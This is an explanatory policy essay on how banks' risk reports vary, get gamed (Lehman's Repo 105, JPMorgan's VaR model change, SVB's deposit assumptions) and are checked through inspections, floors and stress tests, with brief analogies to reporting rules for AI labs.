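Two banks may report different figures because they hold different portfolios. In the second round of the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), supervisors ruled out that explanation by giving 17 banks in nine countries identical imaginary portfolios, which each bank ran through its own models in June 2013. The supervisors then calculated how much capital each bank would have to hold. That amount depends partly on a multiplier, which each bank's supervisor sets at 3 or higher, so the Committee calculated it twice, once with the actual multipliers and once with all of them set to 3.

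| Portfolio | Multiplier | Lowest capital | Highest capital | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler positions | Actual | €8.6 million | €18.5 million | 24% |
| Simpler positions | 3 for every bank | €8.0 million | €18.5 million | 26% |
| All positions | Actual | €6.3 million | €19.7 million | 26% |
| All positions | 3 for every bank | €6.3 million | €19.7 million | 30% |

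For the portfolio with every position in it, one bank would have needed three times as much capital as another.

In the first round, with 15 banks, about a quarter of the variation came from supervisors' multipliers, according to the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*. Banks typically did not disclose these multipliers, so outside readers couldn't correct for them. By the second round, supervisors were using a narrower range of multipliers, and almost all of the variation came from the banks' models. Applying the same multiplier to every bank made the relative spread slightly larger, which suggests that supervisors had tended to set higher multipliers for banks whose models gave low figures.

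The Committee also recalculated VaR with three choices fixed for everyone: how much past data to use, how to scale the result to a longer period, and how to read off the percentile. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the daily profits and losses that the banks' models calculated for the same positions. Banks also disagreed about how far gains in one position would offset losses in another. For the portfolio with all positions, this offsetting reduced VaR by between 60% and 87%, so if the separate VaRs added up to 100, one bank would report 40 and another 13.

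A standard formula did not always make banks' figures more consistent. Ten banks also tested portfolios of hedged positions in packaged credit risk, for which the rules set a standard charge as a minimum for the results of the banks' own models. The standard charge varied more across banks than any of the modelled figures. Every bank used the same formula, but each entered its own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default and how much lenders would then lose.

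The test portfolios were much smaller than real ones, so the exercise shows how much banks' figures could differ rather than how much they do. The Basel Committee also did not try to judge which banks were right, and it defended some variety by arguing that the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk the same way. That is a good reason to let banks manage their risks with different models, but a weaker one for using different models to produce a figure meant for comparison, since a bank can report a standard figure and still rely on its own.

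### 100,000 portfolios with the same answers

Identical positions can produce different reports, and the same report can fit more than one set of positions. *Gauging Form PF* (Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay, 2015) measured how much risk can vary among hedge funds that give the same answers on the form.

They imagined a fund with $500 million of investors' money. It buys $450 million of shares it expects to do well, and it borrows and sells $450 million of shares it expects to do badly. A computer ranked 784 large US companies on past performance, picked 25 at random from the top fifth to buy, and picked 20 from the bottom fifth to sell. It then set the amounts so that the fund would neither gain nor lose when the whole market moved. No holding exceeded 5% of the fund's value, the size above which a manager must report it.

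Flood and colleagues ranked the shares in two ways and built 100,000 portfolios for each ranking. On Form PF, funds holding these portfolios would all report the same assets, borrowing and strategy, and no loss if share prices fell by 5% or 20%.

Flood and colleagues then calculated how each portfolio would have performed from 2009 to 2013, including its expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR. Under one of the two rankings, the riskiest portfolio's expected shortfall was between 85% and 278% above the median, depending on the version of the measure. A regulator could therefore receive identical forms from a typical fund and from one whose expected shortfall was nearly four times as high.

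The fixed shocks missed some risks because they changed prices uniformly. A fund that has bought bank stocks and bet against software stocks may have no exposure to the market as a whole, but it will lose heavily if software does well while banks do badly. A uniform shock doesn't reveal that risk, just as it doesn't reveal the risk in Amaranth's bet on natural gas.

Adding one more answer, the portfolio's VaR, made a large difference. Flood and colleagues generated five million portfolios for each ranking and kept 100,000 whose one-day VaR rounded to 1.00%. Among these, the riskiest portfolio's expected shortfall was only 15% to 85% above the median, depending on the ranking. The improvement might be smaller in practice, because Form PF lets managers choose their own version of VaR and lets funds that don't regularly calculate VaR omit it.

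These ranges depend on the most extreme of 100,000 portfolios, so most pairs of funds with matching forms would differ by much less. But the simulation favored the form, since the funds owned only ordinary shares and nobody was trying to hide anything. A follow-up, *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), added options. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR), which published both papers, reported that options made the form significantly less precise. An option's value may hardly change until a share price passes a certain level and then change very quickly, so a few fixed shocks can miss most of the risk.

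More questions would help, but firms would need more time to answer them. Federal officials estimated that each Form PF filing took a firm about 53 hours. Regulators can use the simulation to choose questions, because it requires only a blank form and public share prices. They can test how much a draft question narrows the range before they ask any firm to answer it. A regulator designing a form for AI labs could do something similar by inventing labs with very different risks and checking whether their answers would differ.

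### Where the figure stops

Two firms' figures are comparable only if they cover the same parts of each business. Liu, Ryan and Tan, who extended Jorion's work to the risk of the whole bank, point out that companies disclose market risk one type or one activity at a time, leaving readers to combine the figures. VaR does combine the risks from interest rates, currencies and share prices in one number, but most banks publish it only for what they trade. Longdate's trading VaR is therefore zero if it plans to hold its bonds to maturity.

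*Accounting for Financial Stability* (Bischof, Laux and Leuz, 2020) found that before the 2008 crisis, banks disclosed relatively little about the exposures that turned out to matter. They disclosed more only after those exposures had become a major concern. If regulators wait until a risk is widely feared before requiring disclosure, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

Even the measured size of an industry depends on definitions. US hedge funds had about $2.6 trillion in assets minus debts at the end of 2013, according to public sources. Flood and colleagues got $4.1 trillion from Form PF for the same date, mainly because their total included investments made with borrowed money. A few months later the SEC published a total of $5.0 trillion, based on gross assets. Fund managers had also classified about 18% of the $4.1 trillion under the strategy "Other".

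Bank regulators responded to problems like these by making their forms stricter. The Riksbank's *Transparency for efficiency and financial stability* describes how, from 2015, the Basel Committee rebuilt Pillar 3 around common templates and clear definitions so that readers could compare banks across countries.

### Someone who checks the answers

Some banks still fill in the templates incorrectly. Each year the European Central Bank (ECB) compares the figures that large banks publish under Pillar 3 with those they report to it confidentially. The ECB's *Accompanying note to the publication of 2024 Pillar 3 information* (2025) reports that 92% of the published key figures initially matched. After the ECB raised the discrepancies, 36 of the 106 banks republished their reports in whole or in part, and the share rose to 96%. Some banks had used the wrong units, and others had reported a liquidity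 ratio for a single day instead of the required twelve-month average.

A newer template, on climate risk, worked less well. Of the 86 banks that had to publish climate disclosures, 23 gave the unit of measurement for their main figure but not the figure itself. Another nine put the figure in the column for the year.

The ECB could find these mistakes because it had a second set of figures to compare with the published ones. A match shows that a bank gave the public and its supervisor the same number, but the number may still be wrong, since both copies come from the bank.

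Who enforces the rules also seems to affect how much banks disclose. European banks faced nearly the same risk disclosure rules twice, first under the accounting standard IFRS 7 and then under Pillar 3, which bank supervisors enforced. Bischof (2009), in *The Effects of IFRS 7 Adoption on Bank Disclosure in Europe*, studied 171 banks in 28 countries and found that disclosure generally improved after banks adopted IFRS 7, though by very different amounts depending on how countries enforced the rules.

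*A Tale of Two Supervisors* (Bischof, Daske and colleagues, 2022) found that banks disclosed substantially more after Pillar 3 repeated disclosure rules that already applied to them, which suggests they had not been complying fully before. The increase was larger where the central bank supervised banks and where supervisors had more resources. The banks' shares also became easier to trade, but only once bank supervisors were enforcing the rules.

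Both sets of rules took effect around the start of the financial crisis, so nervous investors might have pushed banks to disclose more anyway. *A tale of two regulators* (Bischof, Daske and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study, found a larger increase in disclosure among banks at greater risk of distress, which could be explained by either the rules or investor pressure. The differences between countries with stronger and weaker bank supervisors are harder to attribute to the crisis alone. This suggests that legislators writing rules for AI labs should think as carefully about which agency receives the reports, and how well staffed it is, as about the wording of the questions.

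Evidence from outside the European Union supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. *The Impact of Pillar 3 Disclosures on Asymmetric Information and Liquidity* covers the 54 largest banks in Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa and the UK. It measures the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a bank's shares, which tends to widen when traders fear that someone else knows more than they do. The gap narrowed after Pillar 3 reporting began, except in South Africa and Singapore. A July 2026 review by the European Banking Authority found that national supervisors' practices for checking Pillar 3 reports were efficient overall but not fully consistent between countries (EBA, 2026).

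Enforcement works best when a rule has one correct answer. A supervisor can make a bank correct a ratio calculated over the wrong period. But *Can Supervisors Enforce Transparent Reporting When The Rules Leave Room for Management* (Bischof, Elfers and Rudolf, 2024) points out that formal enforcement isn't available when managers use discretion that the accounting rules allow. A bank can, for example, pick the most flattering of several permitted assumptions without breaking the rules.

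## How did financial firms game the numbers they had to report?

Financial firms have made their reported risks look smaller without reducing the risks themselves. They changed the day on which they measured risk, the assets they counted, the model they used or the assumptions they made, often without clearly breaking a rule.

### Lehman at the end of the quarter

In mid-2007, investors began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Selling assets would have reduced Lehman Brothers' leverage, but the bank could no longer sell many of its property holdings without a large loss, and low sale prices would have cast doubt on the values it gave the rest. It turned increasingly to a device it called Repo 105. Valukas reconstructed the device for the court that handled Lehman's bankruptcy in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

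In an ordinary repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards for slightly more. This is a loan, so the firm keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records a debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, and used the unusually large margin to justify recording a sale. An imaginary firm with 10 of equity shows the effect:

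| Step | Assets | Debts | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | 200 | 190 | 20 |
| The firm hands over 21 of bonds for 20 of cash and records a sale | 200 | 190 | 20 |
| It uses the cash to repay other debts | 180 | 170 | 18 |
| After the quarter ends, it borrows 20, repays the cash and takes back the bonds | 200 | 190 | 20 |

Assets stay at 200 in the second row because the firm also records an asset of 1 for its right to get the extra bonds back. With an ordinary repo, leverage in the third row would still be 20, because the firm would have replaced one debt with another.

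Lehman's transactions usually lasted seven to ten days, and their volume jumped just before each reporting date. The table gives Lehman's net leverage, which leaves out some assets, such as securities held as collateral.

| Quarter-end | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
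| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Papers prepared by Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, defined a material item as one that moved net leverage by 0.1 or more. Repo 105 moved it by well over ten times that amount.

Lehman's reported leverage fell by 4.0 over these two quarters and would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105, so the reported trend was about right. But comparisons with rivals were misleading, since Lehman's staff believed that no other large investment bank still used such transactions.

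The transactions had little other purpose. They cost more than ordinary repos, which Lehman could have arranged with the same securities and much the same counterparties. No US law firm would give the legal opinion Lehman needed, so it ran the program through its London subsidiary under an opinion based on English law. Bart McDade, who soon became Lehman's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email.

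Valukas did not decide whether the accounting complied with the relevant standard. He found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Lehman's reports were misleading either way, because Lehman had not disclosed the practice and had told readers that it treated all repos as loans. Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators all told him they hadn't known about the practice.

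### Averages instead of snapshots

Window dressing, or briefly changing a position around a reporting date, continued after Lehman's collapse. When banks began publishing the Basel leverage ratio in 2015, some countries let them calculate it from quarter-end balance sheets, while others, including the United States, required averages over the quarter. The Bank for International Settlements reported in 2018 that euro-area and Swiss banks, which used quarter-end figures, sharply reduced their repo borrowing at those dates and rebuilt it soon afterwards. The swings were smaller among American and British banks, which used averages.

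That comparison is the best evidence that averaging works, although the countries' banks also differ in other ways. Averaging reduces the effect of a brief cut in assets. If a bank removes 50 units of assets for seven days in a 90-day quarter, its quarter-end figure falls by 50, but its daily average falls by only about 4.

The same problem affects the extra capital that regulators require from the most systemically important banks. Regulators score these banks on measures such as size and links to other firms, largely using year-end data. Economists at the European Central Bank found in 2019 that the banks cut back on a range of activities at year-end, and that banks with more to gain cut back more. The Basel Committee responded to both forms of window dressing. In 2019 it told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside their quarter-end figures, and in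 March 2024 it proposed averaging most of the measures behind the systemic-importance scores.

Reporting averages doesn't reveal assets that stay outside the report all year. Before the 2008 crisis, banks sponsored separate companies that borrowed for short periods to buy mortgage securities and other long-term assets. The banks often didn't have to count these assets as their own. When the lenders withdrew in 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of such assets onto its balance sheet, although no contract required it to. To catch this, a regulator has to decide which assets and activities a report covers based on who will bear the losses, which in Citigroup's case couldn't be determined from the contracts alone.

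### A new model at JPMorgan

In early 2012 traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, were building an enormous position in credit derivatives. Rivals called one of the traders the London Whale. In January the position pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new VaR model that the unit had developed, and the unit's reported VaR fell by about half, although the traders had not reduced the position and went on adding to it.

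*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is a detailed history of the case. In April JPMorgan told investors that the unit's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, without mentioning the new model. In May it returned to the old model and raised the figure for the same quarter to $129 million.

Part of the difference came from a spreadsheet error, which JPMorgan described in its own 2013 review. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, the correct calculation gives a change of 9.5%, and the mistaken one gives 4.8%. Every measured change was therefore half as large as it should have been, which made the position look much less volatile.

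The error may have been honest. But the unit was over its limit and wanted a lower figure, so its staff had little reason to question a model that produced one. Someone would probably have checked the formula quickly if the spreadsheet had doubled VaR.

The SEC's Item 305 already required a company that makes a material change to its model to explain why and give comparable figures, either by recalculating the previous year with the new model or by also reporting both years with the old one. These figures let investors separate a change in risk from a change in method. The requirement did not prevent the misleading April figure, which appeared in an earnings announcement rather than a formal filing.

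A second measure might have exposed the problem sooner. According to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*, another of the bank's risk gauges projected in February 2012 that the trades could lose $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed the projection as "garbage", but the losses eventually exceeded $6 billion. The projection was this close partly by luck, but such a large gap between two measures of the same position was worth investigating.

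### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

A sensitivity depends on a firm's position and on a prediction of how that position will behave. For a bond, the prediction is easy because the contract gives the dates and amounts of the payments. Deposits have no such schedule, so the bank has to assume a duration for them, and it can change that assumption without buying or selling anything:

loss ≈ (value of assets × their duration − value of deposits × their assumed duration) × rise in rates

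Longdate is the imaginary bank with 40 of five-year bonds, 94 of deposits and 6 of equity. If it treats the deposits as having no duration, it reports a loss of 4 from a two-point rise in rates. Each extra year of assumed duration reduces that loss by 94 × 1 × 0.02 = 1.88. If Longdate assumes 20 months, its reported loss drops below 0.9, or 15% of its equity, the threshold above which supervisors treat a bank as an outlier.

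Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) similarly changed how it measured its interest-rate risk while its actual exposure was growing. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, taking large deposits from technology companies and investing them mainly in long-dated securities. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its failure found that SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. A Federal Reserve report for the fourth quarter of 2021 recorded one such breach. In April 2022, as interest rates were rising, SVB addressed the breach by changing its assumptions about how long its deposits would last, a change the review called "counterintuitive". Over the same period, it removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose further.

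SVB treated its liquidity tests the same way. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its internal test of whether it could meet withdrawals under stress. Management arranged some extra funding, but too slowly, and made the test's assumptions less conservative.

On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Together, these withdrawals would have totaled about 85% of the bank's deposits. Even a careful forecaster might have missed the speed of such an exceptional run. But SVB's depositors were mostly companies from one industry with balances far above the insured limit, and its managers had assumed that this money was more stable than it proved to be.

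In examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors found weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk. They gave only advice or verbal comments until November 2022, when they issued a formal finding that the bank's simulations "are not reliable". They planned to downgrade the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did.

A regulator can cap the assumptions, but the cap has to be loose enough for banks whose deposits really are stable. Basel's standardized method lets a bank treat at most half of its deposits from companies as stable, with an average life of no more than four years. If all of Longdate's deposits came from companies, it could still claim an overall average of two years, and its reported loss would be only 0.24. Readers would be better protected if each bank published its loss under its own assumption next to its loss under a common one, so that they could see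 how much of the result depended on depositors staying.

### How common is underreporting?

Lehman, JPMorgan and SVB are famous because things went wrong there, so their cases can't show how often firms skew their figures. Three groups of researchers looked for a pattern of skewed reporting across many banks.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses data from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. It counts exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter however much risk the bank takes, so extra exceptions are evidence that the bank understated its VaR.

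The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected number, but the rate was 0.09 in 2002–06 and 1.52 in 2007–09. The crisis explains part of the jump, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for conditions affecting all banks that quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Banks short of equity have the most to gain from the lower capital requirement that a low VaR brings. The effect was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

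A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis might have both lost equity and had a poor model. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues used the Basel rule that a bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier, which gives a bank with four a strong reason to be careful. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. Exceptions tend to cluster, so part of this difference may reflect runs of exceptions that had already begun, but the main result held in a separate test that accounted for earlier exceptions.

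*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared different banks' estimates of default risk on the same loan. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, and US regulators collect each large bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. The data covered 15 banks and almost 15,000 credit facilities from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. Across whole portfolios, the gap was as large as one percentage point, and the median estimate in the sample was 0.7%.

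The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that the low-capital banks were not just more optimistic lenders. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to challenge an estimate. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well. One limitation is that each loan's benchmark came from few banks, an average of 2.4 per facility. The version published in 2018, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reached the same conclusion.

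*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) comes closest to an experiment. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to set the capital they held against loans, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a large bank would have some loans whose capital depended on its estimates of default risk and others whose estimates had no effect on capital. This let Behn and colleagues compare the two kinds of estimate for the same company in the same year.

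When the estimate affected capital, it was 22% to 29% lower. The averages for the two groups of loans show the same bias:

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues estimated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the modelled loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

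### Goodhart's law

The German banks' worst underestimates were for loans they made after the reform, where a supervisor had no earlier figure for comparison. Estimates for existing borrowers barely changed when a portfolio moved to the new system.

Some of this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose ten banks estimate the risk of a borrower whose true probability of default is 1%, and their estimates range from 0.6% to 1.4%. The bank with the 0.6% estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and is most likely to win the business. If this happens with every borrower, each bank ends up with the loans whose risk its own model underestimates, even if all ten models are right on average. This is unlikely to explain the whole German result, given the higher interest rates, because a bank that honestly thought a loan was safe would not charge extra for it.

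In 1975, writing about the money supply, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. Behn and colleagues quote the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A bank's estimate of default risk was informative while the bank used it only to choose and price loans. Once a lower estimate also reduced the capital the bank had to hold, the bank had a second reason for choosing it. An AI lab would have a similar reason to prefer low figures if reporting high ones led to restrictions.

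Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics applied the law to finance in a 2002 article, "The Emperor Has No Clothes", and argued that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it for their own purposes. One reason is that banks can manipulate the measure. Suppose a bank sells insurance against an event that happens on one day in 200. It collects a premium every day, but its 99% VaR may not change at all, because VaR at that level doesn't cover events rarer than one day in 100. The bank can therefore meet its target by shifting risk into those rarer events.

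Danielsson's other reason applies even if every bank is honest. If regulators make many banks use similar models, a rise in volatility leads them all to sell at once, like the two banks in "Risk Topography" that owned the same securities. The models were fitted to data from a period when the banks were not acting together, so they fail in the crisis the regulation was meant to prevent.

The three studies support a narrower version of his claim, that the figures become less reliable as the reward for distorting them rises. The claim is too strong if it means that regulatory models become useless, because banks' VaR figures still gave some information about changes in their risk while regulators were using them to set capital.

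### Penalties, inspections and floors

The Basel penalty for VaR exceptions was supposed to discourage banks from underreporting VaR to lower their capital requirements, but it can leave a bank that underreports no worse off than an honest one. A bank's required capital is roughly its ten-day VaR times a multiplier, which starts at 3 and rises to 4 if the bank has ten or more exceptions in a year. Suppose the true VaR is 100, so an honest bank holds 300. A bank that reports 75 holds 225. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, it will have about ten exceptions in a year. Its multiplier then rises to 4, and its requirement returns to 4 × 75 = 300.

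The multiplier therefore corrects the understatement without penalizing the bank for it, and the bank has meanwhile operated with a quarter less capital. By the time the multiplier rises, the bank may find it easier to raise money. Closer scrutiny is a further burden, and supervisors can order a bank to fix its model, but Begley and colleagues found underreporting with all these measures in force. To deter it, a penalty would have to cost the bank more than it saved by underreporting, including the value of raising capital later.

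Inspections have a better record. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' internal models that took around 100 staff and included more than 200 on-site investigations. When it finished in 2021, the ECB reported that the corrections had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it had reviewed. The review shows that inspectors can find and correct low figures, but not that the figures will stay correct once the inspectors leave.

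The Basel Committee also limited how much a bank can gain from its models. Under rules agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This floor limits the worst cases without requiring anyone to prove manipulation, but it still allows moderate understatement. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for modelled loans and 62% for the others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the modelled figure was about 80% of the standard one, which is above the minimum, so the floor would not have applied. Regulators and banks also have little experience with the floor so far. In the United States, federal agencies were still proposing changes to bank capital rules in March 2026, according to a post on a Columbia Law School blog.

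The German study also suggests a simpler check, which is to compare the default probabilities that banks reported with the interest rates they charged. The interest rates predicted defaults better, because a bank that underprices a risky loan loses its own money. Supervisors could not make this comparison because they did not see the interest rates on the loan contracts.

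## What makes a stress test informative?

Unlike a sensitivity, a stress test changes many conditions at once, and it follows a bank through the crisis for two years or more. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs its annual test in six steps:

| Step | What happens | An imaginary bank |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The Fed describes a severe recession. | Unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by 30%. |
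| Firm data | Each bank reports its loans, securities and other positions in detail. | It has 100 of risk-weighted assets and 12 of capital. |
| Model | The Fed's equations turn the scenario into losses and revenues for each type of business. | Many borrowers default, while lending still brings in some income. |
| Projected losses | The Fed adds up the results quarter by quarter. | It loses 6 and earns 3.5, so its capital falls to 9.5. |
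| Hurdle | The Fed compares the lowest point with the required minimum. | Its ratio of 9.5% is well above the minimum of 4.5%. |
| Consequence | The Fed sets an extra layer of capital, the stress capital buffer. | It must hold a buffer of 3%. |

The buffer comes from a formula, which the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) sets out:

buffer = the larger of (fall in capital ratio + a year's dividends) and 2.5%

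The imaginary bank's ratio falls by 2.5 points and its dividends come to 0.5 points, for a total of 3%. A harsher scenario or a more pessimistic model therefore means the bank's owners must put up more of their own money. Til Schuermann, who helped run the first American test, explains in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that the European Central Bank and the Bank of England use judgement instead of a formula to turn results into requirements.

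### Why investors believed the 2009 test

In early 2009 investors suspected large US banks of hiding mortgage losses, and the banks couldn't credibly reassure them. The Treasury and the Fed tested 19 institutions against a scenario in which unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. They projected losses of about $600 billion and found that ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75 billion in total, which they had six months to raise. Nine raised the money privately, and the Treasury provided capital to the tenth, the car lender GMAC. Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and the cost of insuring against large banks' default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

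The test succeeded even though its adverse scenario assumed lower unemployment than the 9.3% average that 2009 brought. It helped that the regulators published results for each bank and that more than half of the banks fell short. But the law professor Kathryn Judge, in "Stress Testing During Times of War", stresses that the Treasury had promised public capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough. A regulator without such funding has a strong reason to pass a weak bank, because announcing the bank's weakness could start a run that the regulator can't stop.

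Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury at the time and agrees that the backstop mattered a great deal. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) notes that all but one of the 19 banks had already taken government capital, just under $190 billion in total. The government was also guaranteeing bank borrowing, so the test alone can't explain the recovery.

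European regulators tried something similar without a common fund that could put capital directly into banks. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks, failed seven and put the total shortfall at €3.5 billion. Both Irish banks in the test passed. Four months later Ireland agreed to an €85 billion international rescue, after its banks' losses overwhelmed the state's finances. The test had counted losses on government bonds only in banks' trading books, although the banks held most of those bonds outside their trading books.

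Eight banks failed the 2011 test, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4%, about twice the hurdle. But the test hadn't covered a loss of funding. In October 2011, Dexia's short-term lenders withdrew, and Belgium bought the bank's Belgian banking business. One advantage over the 2010 test was that regulators published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's debt. Investors who distrusted the official results could apply their own loss estimates to those holdings, which made the exposure data more useful to them than the pass marks.

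### Publishing the results

Publishing stress test results can also do harm. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra argue that disclosure helps investors price a bank's risk and makes it harder for supervisors to ignore a weak bank, but they also identify four costs.

Disclosing bad news can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose one of ten banks will run short of cash next month, and nobody knows which. All ten gain by agreeing now to lend to whichever bank it is. If a regulator names the weak bank first, the other nine have no reason to agree.

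Banks may also choose assets that make the next result look good over ones that will do well in the long run. Investors may overreact because each has to guess how the others will respond to the same news. And if official results are widely available, traders may spend less on their own research, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra still favored publishing results because doing so improves financial stability. Their argument also implies that the best policy depends on the circumstances. In 2009, for example, investors already assumed the worst about nearly every bank, so there was little mutual insurance left to lose.

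### Keeping the model secret

A separate question is whether banks should know how the regulator calculates their losses. Suppose a bank has 10 of capital and 100 to lend, and must have at least 5 left after the test. The regulator's model is right about the risk of business loans but underestimates the risk of office loans.

| What the bank lends on | Loss in the model | Capital left in the model | True loss in a crisis | Capital really left |
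|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 6 | 4 (fails) | 6 | 4 |
| Office loans | 4 | 6 (passes) | 10 | 0 |

If a regulator publishes its stress-test model, a bank can pass by switching to assets whose risk the model underestimates, such as office loans, and a crisis would then wipe it out. Other banks can read the same model, so they may all buy the same assets.

Keeping the model secret can make banks too cautious about socially useful investments. If the bank thinks the model's loss on office loans could be either 4 or 12, it may avoid them and buy government bonds, even in a year when the loans are sound and the local economy needs them. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, analyzes the trade-off between this caution and the gaming that results from disclosure. In their analysis, the regulator can reduce the caution by making a secret test easier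 to pass. Some disclosure may still be better, for instance when a capital shortfall would do little damage, because gaming then does society less harm.

Their result depends on the regulator's model being wrong in ways that banks can spot. If the model were perfect, a bank could pass only by becoming safer, and the regulator could publish everything. No regulator has such a model for banks, and anyone building one for AI labs would start with far less data.

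### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

For years the Fed described its models in general terms and withheld the details a bank would need to reproduce its results. Bank trade groups sued in December 2024. On October 24, 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models and take public comments each year on the scenarios and any material model changes, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

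Banks argue that the test is effectively a legal rule because it sets binding capital requirements, and US agencies must let the public comment on rules. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, and other trade groups make this argument in a joint letter. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). A bank can't plan its capital sensibly if its requirement changes for reasons it can't see.

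Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. He also expects the comments to be one-sided, since banks will object to models that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them. Yearly consultation could also slow the Fed's response to new risks. He cites the official stress test of the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks before the 2008 crisis.

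His best evidence of gaming is that in the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have become too expensive to renew, so they offered little real protection.

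The Bank Policy Institute, a group that represents large banks, calls such concerns misplaced or significantly overstated. In 2018 remarks reprinted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair, accepted that there was some risk but said examiners could guard against it. The recession contracts support both sides. Supervisors eventually dealt with them, but only after banks had used them to improve their results. The banks did this without seeing the full models, because knowing the general shape of the scenario was enough, so keeping the model secret prevents only some gaming.

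Barr's sharpest objection is to changes the Fed made before anyone had commented. In his October 2025 statement on the proposals, he calculated that the Fed's new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because the model would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and costs.

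The Fed's 2026 stress test can't settle the argument, because banks' capital buffers didn't depend on the result and the banks had less reason than usual to game it. In February the Fed had frozen the buffers until 2027. Barr (2026) dissented because he wanted requirements to reflect each bank's latest risks. The test covered 32 banks and generally used the Fed's 2025 models while the Fed read the comments. It assumed that unemployment would peak at 10%, house prices would fall by about 30% and commercial property prices would fall by about 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks' capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

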